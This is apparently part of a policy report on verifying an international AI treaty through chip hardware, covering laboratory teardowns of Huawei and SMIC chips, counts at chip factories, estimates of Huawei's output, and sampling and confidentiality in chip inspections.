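For an inspector checking a ban on better fabrication, the number of manufacturing steps may matter as much as the finished density, which is almost the same for SMIC's process and N6. SMIC appears to have used the double-doubling method on the lowest wires as well, whereas the wires on N6 needed only a single doubling. The extra doubling would require more masks and create more chances for patterns to be misaligned.

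### The Intel headline and the benchmarks

The N+3 report attracted attention mainly because the lowest wires in the Kirin 9030 have a smaller pitch (32.5 nm) than those in Intel's newest processors, the Panther Lake chips made on its 18A process (36 nm). Ahmad and Wagner put the comparison in their title, then called it true but "cherry picked". The Tom's Hardware article *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* also says the comparison is not really justified.

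One reason is that Intel chose 36 nm for Panther Lake. The 18A process can make wires at 32 nm, but Panther Lake relies heavily on larger cells designed for speed. Another reason is that Intel puts the power wiring on the back of the die. SMIC still fits 38 per cent fewer transistors per square millimetre than Intel's most compact 18A cells.

None of the images showed the Kirin 9030's speed or power use, so Ahmad and Wagner relied on benchmark tests of working phones, several by outside reviewers. Huawei's fastest core drew 4.5 watts. Apple's low-power core drew 1 watt and did 20 per cent more work on whole-number calculations, making it more than five times as efficient. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs and part from the newer TSMC processes Apple uses, but the tests do not separate the two.

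Benchmarks could, however, help to show whether Huawei had redesigned the smallest cores or only shrunk them, which the photographs had not settled. Those cores did 14 per cent more whole-number work per clock cycle than their predecessors. A finer process can raise the clock speed or reduce power use, but it does not by itself increase the work done per cycle, so Ahmad and Wagner concluded that Huawei had improved the design. Huawei had also doubled the memory cache that these cores share, which may account for some of the gain. This kind of evidence could help to distinguish a breach of the draft treaty's clause on chip design from a breach of its clause on fabrication.

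The Kirin 9030's graphics processor is a small test of estimating performance from structure. It has six graphics units, up from four in its predecessor, and its clock is 11 per cent faster. Multiplying the two increases predicts a gain of about 67 per cent, and two benchmarks showed gains of 70 and 79 per cent. The estimate was close, but the design of the units had also changed, and the clock speeds did not come from the images.

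### How far the two laboratories agree

TechInsights and SemiAnalysis both identify the Kirin 9030 as an N+3 chip, and both place N+3 in the 7-nm class, less advanced than commercial 5 nm. SemiAnalysis had already estimated that N+3 lay between 7 nm and 5 nm, according to an article in Tom's Hardware. The firms' agreement is some evidence that the classification is right, because they are rivals. SemiAnalysis used its report to advertise its new laboratory and accuse TechInsights of underinvesting, so it had a reason to publicise any mistake by TechInsights. But the public can compare only the classifications, because TechInsights sells its measurements.

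In 2023 Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC's N+3 process could exceed 130 million transistors per square millimetre, and they expected a true 5-nm chip from SMIC in 2025 or 2026. N+3 arrived in 2025, but its density was 13 per cent below that figure.

Both laboratories say that SMIC made the chip without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. SemiAnalysis's cross-sections did not prove this, and the conclusion depends partly on trade restrictions. According to CSIS, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of complete EUV machines, and the Netherlands agreed not to license their sale to China. Analysts would need better evidence than wire spacing to detect whether SMIC had secretly obtained one.

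Huawei's next processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, will be harder to classify. It has two stacked dies, each about 11.13 × 10.84 mm, according to an October article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Huawei нашла новый способ сделать SoC Kirin плотнее, не уменьшая транзисторы* (2026). One die holds the logic and the other mostly memory. The article says SMIC presumably used N+3 for the logic die and N+2 for the other, but confirming this would require cutting through both.

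Huawei calls its stacking technique LogicFolding. Ahmad and Wagner had described it as dividing a single block of logic between dies to shorten the wires. The arrangement in the new chip sounds simpler, and Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, likens it to AMD's method of stacking extra memory on a processor. Either way, Huawei fit more transistors into the same footprint without a finer manufacturing process.

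### Huawei's AI accelerators

Phone chips are useful evidence about fabrication, but the design clause concerns AI chips. Laboratories have published much less about AI chips, and their findings are mostly about where the parts came from.

TechInsights bought a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2, and ground down its Ascend 910B processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. The laboratory traced the die to TSMC. A source told Reuters that the TSMC chip was one of several in the product, as The Japan Times (2024) reported. TSMC said that it had supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to The Star's *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (2024). The laboratory's finding and TSMC's statement could both be true because the dies had reportedly reached Huawei through another customer. The teardown could identify the factory, but TSMC's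 own records were needed to identify the buyer.

Bloomberg Law took the discovery as a sign that China was still struggling to make enough advanced chips of its own. That may be right, but one or a few cards are too small a sample to estimate what share of the dies came from TSMC. SMIC was making dies for the same processor, so a different card might have contained those instead.

TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had completed its first analyses of the successor, the 910C, and released them to some subscribers. The main results, which became public on 3 October, were that the chip contained TSMC dies and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* reports that the memory was HBM2E, a generation older than the H100's, and that mass shipments of the 910C had begun earlier in the year. The use of old foreign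 memory fits the view that Huawei was drawing on a stockpile.

This case is the best public confirmation of the method because TSMC, in a reply reported by Notebookcheck, accepted that it had made the die. SMIC has had little reason to confirm that it made any of the Kirin processors.

No laboratory appears to have published a teardown of the newest accelerators, Huawei's Ascend 950 series, so the public has only Huawei's claims and outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the processor has two dies of about 400 mm² each, compared with two of about 665 mm² in the 910C. It suggests that Huawei chose smaller dies because it now depends more on SMIC, and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect.

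The first model, the 950PR, reached customers in 2026 with a claimed speed of 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second, according to CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США. Huawei выпустила новый ИИ-чип* (2026). That gives a TPP of 6,240, unless another precision yields a higher figure. McGuire's comparison with Nvidia implies a TPP of about 12,600 for the 910C. If these numbers are right, TPP fell by half from one generation to the next, and performance density fell from roughly 9.5 to 7.8. An inspector who expected TPP to rise steadily would have seen it fall while Huawei was becoming less dependent on foreign factories.

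Memory is the part of the 950 that most needs independent checking. Huawei promised that the 950PR would use Huawei's own high-bandwidth memory, with up to 1.6 TB per second of bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. CNews gives 1.4 TB per second for the card that went on sale. A teardown could show who made the memory dies, as it did for the 910C. It would also have to distinguish the 950PR from the 950DT, a version planned for late 2026 with 4 TB per second of memory bandwidth. A photograph of the processor die would not be enough, because both versions use the same one.

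TechInsights' work on the Kirin 9030 established that SMIC's N+3 process works for a phone chip of about 140 mm². The firm's *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) draws on that work to argue that N+3 will not be viable for data-centre chips, because yields would be too low on dies much larger than a phone processor's. This is a forecast about yield, and a government willing to pay for many discarded dies might use the process anyway.

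### What was right, late, wrong or disputed

Laboratories have a good record of identifying the processes and factories that made the chips they examined. No later finding overturned the basic identification in any of the cases below, although full reports cost money and few outsiders can repeat the work. Most mistakes were in process labels and forecasts.

| Chip | Delay before publication | What has held up | What was wrong, disputed or unknown |
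|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chip | 10 to 12 months | SMIC made 7-nm-class logic | SemiAnalysis first called the process N+2, not N+1 |
| Kirin 9000S | 6 days | SMIC used N+2 | Yield and design software disputed |
| Kirin X90 | About a month | N+2, not 5 nm as rumoured | Gave no sign that N+3 was only months away |
| Kirin 9030 | About two weeks | N+3, with about the density of N6 | Density fell short of the 2023 forecast; details of fin-making uncertain |
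| Ascend 910B | Unclear | TSMC made the die examined | Share of dies from TSMC unknown |
| Ascend 910C | Up to nine months | TSMC dies, with Samsung and SK Hynix memory | Share of dies from TSMC unknown |
| Ascend 950PR | No published teardown | Nothing yet | Performance and origin of the memory unconfirmed |

The delays were shortest for Huawei's phones and laptop, which anyone could buy at launch and which laboratories were waiting for. The mining chip went unnoticed for most of a year because few people were looking for advanced silicon in one. Accelerators go mainly to data centres, so laboratories may have to wait for a sample. If AI chip performance doubles every 28 months, it improves by about 25 per cent during a nine-month delay.

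## Few factories: monitoring fabrication and estimating output

Only a few companies can make the main parts of an advanced AI chip, so inspectors could try to count chips at the factories instead of searching for them later. A count would also provide the total computing power that a country adds each year, which no teardown can. Estimates from outside the factories are still rough. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to about 750,000 AI chips.

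### The main suppliers in 2026

TSMC has almost 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge manufacturing capacity, according to the Institute for Progress. Samsung and Intel are its main rivals, and SMIC is further behind. TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of its 5-nanometre process. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run that process.

Three companies supply nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Micron together have close to 80 per cent of the market, and Samsung has roughly 20 per cent. CXMT, China's main producer of ordinary memory, has been trying to develop HBM. Its experience is relevant because the dies in HBM are much like those in ordinary memory, but it also has to thin, stack and vertically connect them without ruining too many.

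Packaging also depends on TSMC, because almost all leading American AI chips use its CoWoS technique. Nvidia has booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected output. ASML is the only supplier of EUV lithography machines.

The Institute for Progress reported in March that wafers, memory and packaging were oversubscribed, and that some customers were offering TSMC double the usual price for wafers. Buyers in such a market would notice if deliveries fell short, which would give inspectors an independent check on the factories. A treaty that halted AI development might weaken this check by reducing demand.

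These factories also make other chips. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, with much of the rest going to companies such as Apple and Qualcomm. TSMC says the 4-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes used for AI chips share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools. A line that makes phone processors could therefore switch to AI chips, so inspectors would have to watch it too.

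### What inspectors could count

Article VI of the draft treaty would cover memory and logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, and each stage provides a different count for estimating output. Scher and colleagues suggest also monitoring key inputs such as EUV machines.

| Stage | Main companies | What inspectors could count | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography equipment | ASML, for EUV | Machines delivered, moved and retired | Chips made with older kinds of machine |
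| Logic fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC | Wafers started and finished, for each design | How many dies work |
| Wafer testing | Foundries and testing companies | Working dies, and the faulty blocks on each | Dies that never reach the tester |
| HBM production | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Finished stacks, and the layers in each | Which processors the stacks will serve |
| Packaging | TSMC and specialist packagers | Finished chips, and the dies inside each | Dies sent to an undeclared packager |
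| Server assembly | Many manufacturers | Chips, by serial number | Chips sold loose |

The counts are most useful when compared. Suppose a foundry ships 45,000 working dies to a packager, and each finished chip needs one die and six memory stacks. The packager should then need about 270,000 stacks. If it has bought 300,000, inspectors would want to know whether the extra 30,000 are spares or whether another foundry has supplied dies for 5,000 undeclared chips.

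### Following wafers through a factory

Modern factories already keep much of the information that inspectors would need. Wafers usually travel between machines in sealed carriers of 25, and software logs every step. The masks that a wafer has met identify the design on it. The basic accounting check is simple:

Wafers started = wafers shipped + wafers scrapped + increase in wafers still in production

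Inspectors could compare the company's records with its purchases of blank wafers, footage from their own cameras and their own stock counts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes such audits and checks of a factory's claimed capacity. It also proposes a chain of custody, in which companies document each transfer and each period in storage. Seals would show whether anyone had opened a container in transit.

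The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already does similar work. Scher and colleagues cite figures showing that it has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. It also publishes guidelines for building facilities that are easy to inspect, and a verification body could do the same for new chip factories.

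Defective dies are a weak point in the accounting because a factory could report working dies as rejects and then remove them. On a run of 10,000 wafers with 63 H100-sized dies each, understating the yield by ten percentage points would hide 63,000 working dies.

Even if only one die in 10,000 went missing from the same run, the 63 lost dies would be enough for three clusters above the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 16 H100s. Wafers break and testers make mistakes, so no factory can account for its dies that precisely. Inspectors would have to track dies individually and watch the rejects be destroyed. The draft already treats broken or discarded AI chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and the same rule could apply to rejected dies.

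Guarding factory exits would help less with chips than it did with missiles, because one person can carry a sealed box of 25 wafers, which might hold more than 1,000 usable dies. Even for missiles, the United States and Russia dropped continuous monitoring at factory exits from New START, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Stolen dies would still need memory and packaging, so inspectors would have more chances to catch them.

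### How feasible the proposals are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates physical inspection and continuous monitoring of chip factories as highly feasible, and estimates they would take less than a year to prepare. Intelligence work to find unregistered factories gets the same rating. Tracking raw materials and equipment gets only a medium rating, with an estimated one to three years of preparation, partly because many of the materials may not be specific to AI chips. The report counts fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips.

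Other writers are similarly optimistic. Scher and colleagues say monitoring existing production is "quite feasible", although they acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten think chip tracking, transfer controls and factory controls are together technically sufficient today. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of sites.

These are all the writers' judgements, because nobody has tried the system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes strong political will, and Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Those problems could be serious at TSMC, whose customers compete with one another and whose main factories are in Taiwan. Scher and colleagues hope that Taiwan would accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it does with nuclear safeguards.

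The nuclear record supports part of their optimism. In about 50 years of comprehensive IAEA safeguards, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under those safeguards, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities while under the same safeguards, and the agency did not notice. It later gained wider rights to visit undeclared sites, but these are still nearly untested. Inspectors might similarly monitor declared chip factories well for decades and still miss an undeclared one.

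### From wafers to computing power

When inspectors cannot count finished chips, they can estimate a country's output from its wafers:

Total performance = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × performance per die

Take the H100's die, which has an area of 814 mm². A wafer 300 mm across has an area of 70,686 mm², enough for 86.8 such dies if they could fill it completely. Dies are rectangular, so some are lost at the round edge. A common approximation subtracts the wafer's circumference divided by the square root of twice the die area:

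70,686 ÷ 814 − 942 ÷ √(2 × 814) = 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63 dies

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall at random. With D defects per square centimetre and a die area of A square centimetres, the share of dies without defects is e^(−D × A). For dies the size of an H100, that share is about 44 per cent at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and about 9 per cent at 0.3.

Makers can also sell many of the flawed dies. In the best-known version of the H100, up to 12 of the 144 processor blocks can be faulty. If these blocks cover 60 per cent of the die and a defect anywhere else ruins it, the exponent applies only to the other 40 per cent of the area, and the share of dies that can be sold rises considerably.

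| Defects per cm² | Flawless dies per wafer | Usable dies per wafer | Usable dies from 10,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 45 | 455,000 |
| 0.3 | 5 or 6 | 24 | 237,000 |

Tripling the defect density cuts the number of flawless dies by 80%, but the number of usable dies by less than half. Yield is still likely to be the largest source of error, because the defect density is a trade secret. Defect density also usually falls as a factory gains experience, so last year's figure may be wrong this year.

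Smaller dies also increase the number of working processors per wafer. If a designer splits the 814 mm² processor into halves, a wafer holds about 140 of them. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, about 41 are flawless, enough for 20 complete processors instead of five or six. This may be why Huawei's Ascend 950 uses smaller dies. An analyst who assumed the old die size would underestimate Huawei's output.

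### Rival estimates of Huawei's production

McGuire collected several public estimates for 2025 and made two projections, a median case and a deliberately aggressive one. Later figures come from a Wall Street Journal report, relayed in Chinese by World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*. The report's sources expected Huawei to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025.

| Estimate | Finished chips, 2025 | Finished chips, 2026 |
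|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China, cited by McGuire | 200,000 | None given |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | 200,000–300,000 | None given |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | None given |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Wall Street Journal sources, cited by World Journal | About 750,000 | About 1.5 million |

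The estimates may disagree partly because they count different things. A total for "AI chips" might mix single-die 910Bs with two-die 910Cs, or include smaller processors. The estimates were also made at different times. The US government's figure was a forecast from June 2025, whereas the Journal's sources could look back on the whole year. The figures for 2026 are still plans.

The source of the dies is also unclear. McGuire writes that TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs if all of them worked. He suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the dies for the 910B and 910C. In 2024, however, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei relied mainly on SMIC. If Huawei was using up a stockpile of TSMC dies, even an exact count of SMIC's wafers would not have shown how many accelerators Huawei could finish in 2025.

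Even when the number of chips is certain, their total performance depends on the mix of products. World Journal reports that about 750,000 of the chips planned for 2026 belong to the Ascend 950 generation. At a TPP of 6,240 each, these would equal about 296,000 H100s. The total for all the planned chips would be roughly 890,000 H100s if the other 750,000 were all 910Cs, or about 590,000 if they were all single-die 910Bs.

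Calculating how many wafers Huawei would need is a rough test of its plan for the 950. SMIC makes the first model, the 950PR, on its N+3 process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Epoch AI estimates that each processor has two dies of about 400 mm² each, so 750,000 processors would need 1.5 million working dies. A wafer holds about 143 dies of that size. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the figure Chinese sources claimed for SMIC in 2023, 57 per cent of the dies would be free of defects and Huawei would need about 18,000 wafers. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the yield would fall to 14 per cent and Huawei would need about 78,000 wafers.

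China made roughly 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, or 360,000 a year, according to World Journal. On paper, Huawei could reach its target with that output even if yields were poor, but that depends on what counts as "advanced". Tom's Hardware gives a similar figure, 30,000 to 50,000 a month, for all processes at 22 nanometres and below. Only some of those lines could make a 950, and they are also used for phone processors.

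### Memory as a second limit

A die is useless as an AI accelerator without memory, so the number of finished chips cannot exceed the smaller of two figures:

Working dies ÷ dies per chip, or memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip

SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 two-die processors, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because the United States had restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. If all those chips were two-die 910Cs, they would have used 400,000 to 600,000 dies and left about a million without memory.

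The same reasoning works for Nvidia. The Institute for Progress calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for American customers if memory were the limiting input. An H200 has six memory stacks and a B200 has eight of the same kind, so 600,000 stacks are enough for either 100,000 H200s or 75,000 B200s. Packaging is a third limit on output and works the same way.

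The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of the memory supply. If Huawei did ship about 750,000 comparable accelerators in 2025, it must have had far more memory than SemiAnalysis believed. It might have bought more before the restrictions, or the 750,000 figure might include chips that need less memory or none of this type. The teardowns of the 910C could not show how much old Korean memory Huawei had stockpiled.

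Huawei has promised to use its own HBM in the 950PR, so records of foreign HBM sales will be less useful for estimating its future output. A verification body would need counts from Chinese memory factories. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, recently told investors that production capacity was the main constraint on Chinese AI chips for 2026 to 2028, and singled out the lack of advanced processes. If he is right, dies may now be scarcer than memory.

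### China's own supply chain

Monitoring a treaty between the United States and China might be harder than world market shares suggest, because TSMC's share is little evidence of whether SMIC or a factory linked to Huawei is violating it. World Journal reports that Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their advanced output to more than 500,000 wafers a month by 2030, while the Institute for Progress expects TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity to reach 140,000 to 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The Chinese figure may include much older processes, and the plan may not succeed, but if it does, the supply chain will be far less concentrated.

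Ownership is also becoming harder to track. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two factories whose ownership is unclear. Once in full operation, they could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines do now. Patel and colleagues describe a wider network of companies under Huawei's control that make chips, memory, materials, optics and manufacturing equipment. Many were not on the US trade blacklist in 2024, so they could still import advanced tools.

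Some of these factories sit beside restricted ones. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One building made advanced chips and was blacklisted. The other officially ran only older processes, so it could import equipment that its neighbour could not. A company called Pengjin was also building a factory across the street from PXW, a blacklisted maker of advanced logic chips. Equipment could also go to a warehouse first and from there to any factory.

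Wafer accounting would fail at such a site if inspectors had access to only one building, because a wafer could begin in the declared building, receive its finest layers next door and return. Inspectors would have to treat connected buildings as one factory and track equipment as well as wafers. For export controls, Patel and colleagues similarly recommend that officials treat all Chinese factories as interchangeable.

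Technical definitions also leave loopholes. The 2022 US controls covered CXMT's memory process because of its feature spacing. A year later, officials changed how they calculated the spacing, which put the same process just outside the limit. Patel and colleagues add that CXMT renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. A treaty would need to specify how inspectors measure a process, and inspectors would have to take those measurements on actual wafers.

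### Older processes and stacked dies

A country could also make up for an older process by making more chips. Nvidia's V100, which TSMC made on a 12-nanometre process from 2017, has a die almost the same size as the H100's and a TPP of 2,000, so eight V100s match the TPP of one H100. Monitoring only the newest factories would miss such chips, and far more than 20 facilities can make chips at 28 nanometres or below, which the draft treaty defines as advanced.

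Replacing one H100 with eight V100s takes about eight times as much processor silicon and, at 300 watts per V100, raises the power draw from 700 watts to 2,400. It also takes more memory stacks, packages and network connections. A large programme based on old chips would therefore leave more evidence for inspectors at factories and power stations, though this does little to help them find a cluster small enough to fit in an ordinary building.

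Stacking can also cause an undercount, because someone who counts finished packages could miss a second logic die beneath the first. World Journal lists stacked circuits and advanced packaging among Huawei's ways of compensating for its lack of EUV machines. Counts at the foundry would include the hidden die, since every die comes from a wafer, and an X-ray scan at the packaging plant could show how many layers each product contains.

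### Could a country hide a factory?

Advanced chip factories are large, take years to build, and use a lot of electricity, water and purified air. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a covert supply chain would be very difficult to build and that whistleblowers would likely be a strong safeguard. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes watching for the construction of new factories, and says that satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm that an existing factory had shut down.

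The Chinese cases partly support this view. Patel and colleagues published satellite images of several of the suspicious sites, so the buildings were not secret, but what went on inside them was much less certain. A verification body could use satellite images to decide where to look, and its inspectors would then need the right to enter. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends a similar sequence for secret nuclear sites, with cheap methods to identify possible sites and costly, reliable methods to confirm or rule them out.

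Equipment suppliers' sales and service records could also show where chipmaking capacity is growing. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. The tools also need spare parts and servicing. Patel and colleagues argue that if the United States cut off all equipment with any American content, existing Chinese factories would be severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months.

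This dependence may not last. Patel and colleagues write that Chinese factories often install a domestic tool next to its foreign counterpart, run the same experiments on both, and use the results to improve the domestic one. EUV will probably take longest to replace. Analysts cited by World Journal expect China will need at least ten years to catch up with today's machines, and the most pessimistic say 50. But SMIC apparently makes its 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV, so monitoring ASML's EUV machines would not cover the factories about which there is most doubt.

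Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a covert factory could not make frontier AI chips today and probably could not for some years. They expect that to change if dangerous AI systems come to need much less computation, because a smaller and cruder factory might then be enough. They argue that such a factory would still be easier to find than the small data centres that could use its chips.

They regard chips that already exist as the harder problem. Factory monitoring that began now would not find these chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

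## Sampling, confidentiality and trust in the laboratory

A good teardown gives reliable information about the chip examined. To use it as treaty evidence, a verification body would also need to know whether other chips of that model are the same, and would need the country that made the chip to accept the examination and its result. Commercial laboratories largely avoid these problems because they buy their own samples and sell the findings to willing customers.

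### How many chips to examine

Products sold under one name can contain different parts. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in some 16 GB Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max phones and CXMT memory in others. A teardown of a single phone would have missed one of the suppliers.

Suppose a variant makes up a share p of a stock of chips, and inspectors pick n chips at random. The chance that they miss it completely is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the number of samples needed for 95 per cent confidence:

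n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a variant that makes up 1 per cent of a large stock, inspectors need to sample 299 chips at random. If the variant makes up 10 per cent, they need 29.

| Variant's share of the stock | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

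The number of samples needed hardly depends on the size of the stock, unless the stock is small. If 1 per cent of the chips are odd, inspectors would need 258 samples to find at least one in a stock of 1,000, and 299 in a stock of a million. But 1 per cent of a million is 10,000 chips, so a large stock could pass the test and still hide enough chips for a big cluster. Finding at least one of 16 odd chips among 100,000 would take about 17,000 samples. Sampling therefore works well for checking what a country's ordinary chips can do, but poorly for finding a few prototypes.

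The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every variant chip they pick. If they recognise a variant only 80 per cent of the time, they need 373 samples instead of 299. If their instruments cannot detect the difference, taking more samples will not help.

The same arithmetic limits what the published teardowns of Huawei's accelerators can show. Suppose a laboratory opened five Ascend 910Cs, picked at random, and found TSMC dies in all of them. TSMC's share of all 910Cs could still be as low as 55 per cent, because a share that low would produce this result 5 per cent of the time. A laboratory that bought all five from one dealer would know even less, because the chips might have come from a single batch.

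### Getting a random sample

Phones are easy to sample because a laboratory can buy them anonymously in many shops, and the maker cannot know which ones the laboratory will examine. But this method covers only what the maker sells to the public. A chip in a state data centre may never reach a shop, so inspectors would need a right to remove it.

Intelligence agencies might obtain such a chip secretly, but their governments could find it hard to use as evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a "disclosure dilemma", in which a state keeps quiet about a violation because publishing the evidence would expose its sources. A single chip smuggled out of a data centre would also not be a random sample.

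Inspectors with a right of access could number the declared chips and draw a sample from the list. Neither side should control the draw, and cryptographic commitments could keep it fair. Harack and colleagues describe these commitments, which are short codes that fix a piece of data without revealing it. Each side would choose a secret number and publish the code for it, so that neither could change its number after seeing the other's. Both would then reveal their numbers, and the sum would determine which chips to take.

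Inspectors would have to watch technicians remove the chosen chips, then seal them at once, or the operator could substitute others. They should also sample from the whole list of declared chips and not from a few convenient sites, because a sample from three buildings will always miss variant chips that are all in a fourth. Chips missing from the list can't be selected, so sampling can't detect them.

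Destroying 299 accelerators would cost about $9 million, assuming $30,000 each, which is a modest expense. Laboratory time is a much bigger problem. If one microscope takes 38 days to image a layer of an H100-sized die, as calculated earlier, it would need more than 300 years to image ten layers of all 299.

### A few full teardowns and many quick checks

Inspectors could save most of that time by taking apart a few reference chips completely and comparing the rest with them. They would pick perhaps three references at random from the stock, so that the maker could not supply specially prepared ones. Before opening these chips, the inspectors would run test programs, X-ray the packages and photograph the dies through the back with infrared light. The full teardown would then show what a chip with those test results and images contains.

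Inspectors would run the same tests on the other 296 chips without destroying them. If each chip took an hour, this would take about 12 days of continuous work. Imaging ten layers of the three references would take one microscope about three years, or ten microscopes about four months. Inspectors would also tear down any chip that differed from the references. Some of these differences would be false alarms caused by ageing or manufacturing variation. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would add about three teardowns.

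*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar division of labour for catching false performance specifications. Inspectors could check a new device approximately by comparing it with known ones, or precisely by stripping and scanning it to establish its operations per cycle. They would have to check the clock speed separately, perhaps from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

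Baker and colleagues also propose ways to speed up full teardowns. A laboratory could strip several copies of a chip, each to a different depth, and scan all the layers at once. It could also use microscopes with many electron beams. They note that some machines for writing photomasks already have 260,000 beams. These methods would need more equipment and destroy more chips.

Harack and colleagues are much less optimistic about checking finished chips. They write that nobody knows a non-destructive way to prove that an advanced chip complies with an agreement, or any way to prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors could therefore take apart dozens of chips without ruling out a hidden circuit in another. This is a serious objection if a single altered chip could defeat the agreement, for instance by leaking secrets from a secure cluster.

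Missing a few altered chips matters less when inspectors are checking performance. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that random inspection can still constrain cheating that requires changes to a lot of hardware. One secretly improved accelerator adds only one accelerator's worth of computing power, so a cheat would need thousands, and a large enough share of improved chips would show up in a sample. Inspectors also need to detect only differences large enough to change the performance rating, rather than prove that two chips are identical.

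A quick check could still miss some large differences. A designer might double the work each matrix unit does per cycle without visibly changing the outline of the blocks, then use firmware to hide the improvement during tests. Inspectors could guard against this by stripping one matrix unit on each of 29 randomly chosen chips, which would probably expose a variant that made up 10 per cent of the stock. Scanning ten layers of each unit, at an hour and a half per layer, would take about 18 days in total.

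### Protecting the design

A full teardown could give a competitor valuable information. Harack and colleagues write that leading chip designers and foundries owe their lead partly to trade secrets, and that their home governments would see exposure of these secrets as an economic and even a military risk. They expect firms and states to resist strongly unless someone develops an inspection method that protects them.

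How much an inspection would reveal depends on the chip. Any rival with a good laboratory can already buy a Huawei phone and take it apart, so an official teardown would reveal little more. Baker and colleagues say that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design of leading AI chips, which might make further disclosure less harmful. Unreleased chips, military chips and design files are more sensitive.

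Arms-control negotiators have dealt with similar conflicts through managed access, which lets inspectors check an agreed fact while the host hides everything else. Harack and colleagues mention limiting where inspectors can go, measuring an object from the outside, and covering parts of it. They think equivalent techniques for AI hardware would have to be devised before or during negotiations.

The 1987 missile treaty allowed measurements and X-rays that let American inspectors at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk distinguish a permitted missile, the SS-25, from the banned SS-20 without learning how the whole missile worked. Negotiators on chips could likewise agree on a short list of measurements, such as die area, number of blocks and memory layers. But the two missiles differed in size, while two chips of the same size can differ several times over in performance, so chip inspectors would also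 need at least one measurement that reveals more, the number of operations per cycle.

Under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the inspected country could cover the warheads on a missile, and inspectors counted the shapes underneath. Inspectors could similarly count a chip's processor blocks from an infrared image blurred to hide the circuits. As with warheads, the count alone would not show how powerful each block is.

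Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for managed access, the host of a short-notice "challenge inspection" can cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking whether chemicals on the treaty's lists are present. A chip laboratory could similarly report only whether a chip exceeds a limit. The analogy is weaker for unfamiliar designs, because chemists search for known molecules, while chip analysts may first have to work out what they are looking at. The chemical rules have also had little testing in practice, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

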